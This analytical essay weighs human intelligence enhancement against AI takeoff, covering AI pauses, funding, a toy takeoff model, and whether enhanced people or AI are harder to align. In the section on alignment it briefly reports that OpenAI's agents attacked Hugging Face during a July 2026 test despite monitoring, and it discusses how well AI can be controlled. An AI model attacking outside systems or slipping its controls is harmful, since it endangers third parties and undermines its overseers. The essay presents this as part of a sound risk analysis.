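A long pause in AI development would improve the odds that enhanced people arrive before transformative AI far more than faster progress in biology could. Suppose the chance of transformative AI is 10% a year, but in five years governments agree to a 30-year pause that cuts it to 1%. The probability that transformative AI has not arrived by year 35 rises from 2.5% to 44%. If the pause ended then and the yearly chance returned to 10%, that probability would drop to 9% by year 50. Even in Millidge's fastest case, enhanced people would only be starting work as the pause ended.

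Benson-Tilsen regards a pause as a top priority and wants people to use it to develop a lasting solution. Governments can detect large data centres, so a ban can stop companies from doing huge training runs, but it can't easily stop theoretical work that needs only an ordinary computer. The danger would therefore slowly return. He thinks greater intelligence would help people find a lasting solution. If enhancement were the only solution, having it a year sooner would be worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

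This is the strongest part of his case, because a pause removes the main objection to enhancement, that it takes too long. But the pause would have to last decades. The pauses AI companies tried in 2026 covered only part of their work, and the one with a fixed length lasted two weeks.

A government that could delay AI for decades might also decide not to. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* reports that in Bostrom's more recent work, the best delay is usually months or a few years. In his model, waiting longer makes sense only if safety research progresses at a moderate pace, since very fast progress soon makes waiting unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. His calculation concerns the life expectancy of people alive today, many of whom would die during a long pause but might live much longer if superintelligence helped them. Someone who gives more weight to future generations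 would accept a longer delay.

### Who is paying for it

Funding for such work is small. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, opened a grant round for human self-enhancement with a budget of \$2–4 million. The round covered technical research and philosophical work on how people should use the results. Applications closed on 8 July, and the fund planned to announce its recommendations by the end of November. Benson-Tilsen helps assess the applications.

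The round's budget was about a tenth of the \$20–40 million the fund expected to distribute that year. The final amount could be higher, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports \$34.33 million in recommended grants, compared with an original estimate of \$10–20 million.

In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen guesses that \$200 million to \$1 billion, or 50 to 500 times the budget of the grant round, could produce strong genetic enhancement within 5 or 10 years. He was replying to a commenter who expected it to take around 50 years, because doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood before they attempted larger changes. Even if money could shorten the research as much as Benson-Tilsen guesses, the children would need another 20 or 25 years to grow up and start work, for a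 total of 25 to 35 years. If transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the probability that it would still not have arrived by then is 17–28%. If the annual chance is 10%, the probability is 2.5–7%.

### Faster AI under wiser supervision

The fund hopes that enhancement will help people keep pace with AI. Bostrom rejected that hope in a 2014 article for The Conversation. He argued that even a greatly enhanced brain would fall far short of the limits of machine processing, and that smarter people would make faster progress in computer science, so machines would overtake us sooner. He still thought it "on balance beneficial" for more competent people to build and oversee the first superintelligence, even if it arrived somewhat earlier.

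Benson-Tilsen's conclusion depends on enhancement improving people's judgement and safety research at least as much as it speeds up AI. He lists reasons to doubt this in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where he looks for the best arguments against his own position. He argues that greater intelligence would help theoretical AI research a great deal, because that work depends heavily on difficult ideas. It would speed up regulation less, because regulation depends more on explaining the danger to people and giving them time to respond.

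Safety research is also harder to divide among many people. Someone trying to make AI more capable can run an experiment and see whether it worked, but many of the most important safety problems may appear only in systems that don't exist yet. Modest enhancement might therefore mostly help AI development, which can use many fairly able people, while safety research might need a few extraordinary ones.

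One of several replies in tsvibt's earlier essay on the benefits is the reversal test, an argument Bostrom had used. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the safest possible, so a higher level is probably safer. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who opposes enhancement by instinct. But laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a large change in either direction could be disruptive.

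Another reply is that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones. Cutting someone with a knife takes little knowledge, but performing surgery takes a great deal. Extra intelligence might therefore help more with making AI safe than with making it dangerous. Leaders of AI projects might also be more cautious if they understood the risks better, since few of them want to cause a disaster.

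A commenter on part 2 doubted that intelligence leads to such caution. Several million people have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them work on reducing the risk from AI, even though the subject is now well known. Most of them already have other careers, so this doesn't show that they misjudge the risk, but it is a reason not to assume that more intelligent people would choose to work on safety. Bostrom's hope is plausible for enhanced people who grow up among others concerned about the risks, but a higher IQ alone might only speed up AI development.

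### A toy model

A toy model based on Bostrom's equation shows how much faster AI might become. The numbers are illustrative. Let $I$ be the ability of AI systems, $H$ the effort of unenhanced human researchers and $R$ a constant recalcitrance. AI contributes effort in proportion to its ability, at a rate $c$, and enhancement multiplies human effort by $m$:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{mH + cI}{R}$$

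Crossover comes when the AI's effort equals that of the people, at $I = mH/c$. If $H/c = 1$, unenhanced people reach crossover at $I = 1$, while people who are twice as productive reach it at $I = 2$. Enhancement therefore moves crossover to a higher level of ability, because the AI has to catch up with stronger human researchers. But ability also grows faster at every point along the way. The time needed to go from $I_1$ to $I_2$ is

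$$T = \frac{R}{c}\ln\left(\frac{mH + cI_2}{mH + cI_1}\right)$$

With $H/c = 1$ and no enhancement, going from $I = 1$ to $I = 10$ takes $\ln(11/2) \approx 1.70$ in units of $R/c$. It takes 1.67 with $m = 1.1$ (2% less) and 1.39 with $m = 2$ (19% less). The table also covers an earlier and a later stage.

| Stage | Time saved if $m = 1.1$ | Time saved if $m = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| From $I = 0$ to 1 | 7% | 42% |
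| From $I = 1$ to 10 | 2% | 19% |
| From $I = 10$ to 100 | 0.4% | 3% |

Enhancement makes the most difference before AI does much of the work. If $I = 1$ is roughly human-level AI, enhanced people would affect the start date of takeoff more than its speed. By the last stage, AI contributes so much that doubling human effort has little effect. Enhanced people who arrived halfway through a takeoff would therefore do little to speed it up.

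A value of 2 for $m$ is also very high. If each SD of ability multiplies a researcher's output by about 1.6, doubling human effort would require raising every researcher's IQ by about 22 points. If all parents used a method that produced this gain from 2030, only a quarter of researchers would have benefited by 2065. $m$ would then be 1.25, and the middle stage would take 6% less time.

Different assumptions would change these results. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to $I$, the 19% saving would fall to 15%, because more of the time would be spent on later steps, where human effort matters less. If AI still needed ideas that only exceptional people could supply, human and AI effort could not just be added together, and the effect of enhancement might not fade. In the model, enhanced people work on making AI more capable. If they instead worked on safety or persuaded others to stop, $m$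 could fall below 1.

### Could AI speed up biotechnology?

AI could help biologists develop enhancement. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers, in the chapter "A century in a decade", what would happen if AI compressed a hundred years of progress into ten. At that rate, the 15 to 30 years that Millidge allows for the technology would shrink to 1.5 to 3 years. The children would still need 20 years to grow up, so the total would be about 22 or 23 years instead of 35 to 50.

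| Source of delay | How AI could help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right variants | Analysing data and predicting what each variant does | Collecting DNA and test results from millions of people |
| Making healthy eggs and sperm | Designing experiments and running automated laboratories | Waiting for cells and test animals to grow |
| Checking safety | Ruling out bad designs before anyone tries them | Following real children for years |
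| Pregnancy and childhood | Better teaching, and perhaps a shorter apprenticeship | Nine months, then about two decades |
| Approval and adoption | Preparing evidence and answering parents' questions | Political decisions and parents' trust |

AI would help most with invention, and might save many years of work on stem-cell biology. It could do little about the last three rows of the table. A perfect simulation of human development might let doctors skip some observation of real children, but building one would require a far better understanding of the brain than anyone has.

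An AI system that could make biology progress ten times as fast could probably also do much of the research needed to improve AI, and that research doesn't involve waiting 20 years for children to grow up. Takeoff might then be over before the first enhanced child started school. AI-assisted biotechnology would help enhanced people arrive in time only if AI became very useful to biologists and then stopped improving, either because of a technical obstacle or because governments allowed existing systems but banned stronger ones.

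AI would help more with methods for enhancing adults, because they don't require waiting for children to grow up. AI could suggest better drugs or ways to deliver gene editors to the brain. Researchers would still need slow rounds of tests in people, so a large gain within a few years is unlikely even with excellent AI.

A commenter on *New cause area* suggests instead making AI safe first, then using it to develop enhancement quickly and with less risk. This would be the better plan if the first step succeeded. But Benson-Tilsen wants enhanced people to help make AI safe, and under this plan they would arrive only after that was done.

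### Safer because slower, or harder to align?

Enhancement could also replace the AI takeoff instead of preparing for it. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge, argues that people should improve themselves for at least the next 100 years rather than build AI smarter than humans. Millidge thinks creating enhanced people would be the more dangerous choice, because it would be harder to make sure they shared everyone else's values.

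Millidge argues that developers can control an AI in ways that nobody can control a person. They choose its training data, and they can copy it, pause it, restore an earlier version and read at least some of its reasoning. Genetic studies are a poor guide to how a variant affects character, and an experiment on a person's upbringing takes about 20 years. People also vary, so a society that created a million enhanced people would need nearly all of them to have good values, whereas every copy of an AI is the same. He adds that we already know people can be selfish and deceptive, and that power often makes them worse.

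The reply emphasizes that enhanced people would be similar to us and that enhancement would be slow. Most people today have fairly decent values, so slightly modified people raised in ordinary families will probably have them too. AI differs from us far more, which makes its values harder to predict. Enhancement would also go slowly enough for governments to notice problems and pass laws. Enhanced people would need the same air and food as everyone else, and raising them would cost so much that less able people could still find work. Brain size and the limited number of useful genetic variants in the population would also limit progress, at least for a time.

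The similarity between copies of an AI can be a weakness as well as an advantage, because every copy would share any undetected flaw. A commenter on the reply thought society could cope if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, since the other 99% could restrain them, but that a single careless AI project might endanger everyone. The controls that Millidge lists have not always worked. OpenAI could monitor and stop its agents, but they still attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

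Millidge is probably right that people are harder to inspect and correct than AI systems. But slow change gives others time to respond to mistakes, and control over each individual matters less when no individual can copy themselves or improve within weeks. The slow biological route therefore seems less likely than AI to lead to a sudden, irreversible disaster. That advantage would shrink if a government or small group created many enhanced people at once, as Millidge's trillion-dollar programme would allow.

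Slow change can still do serious harm. Commenters on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* and *New cause area* worried about a lasting divide between enhanced people and everyone else. One imagined a country that adopted enhancement and came to look down on a neighbour that had banned it. Benson-Tilsen expects a continuous range of abilities instead of two separate groups, because parents would make different choices and genes only partly determine the result. He also wants the technology to be cheap and widely available. A continuous range is likely while the gains are small, but less certain if some families can add 50 points and others can't afford to add any.
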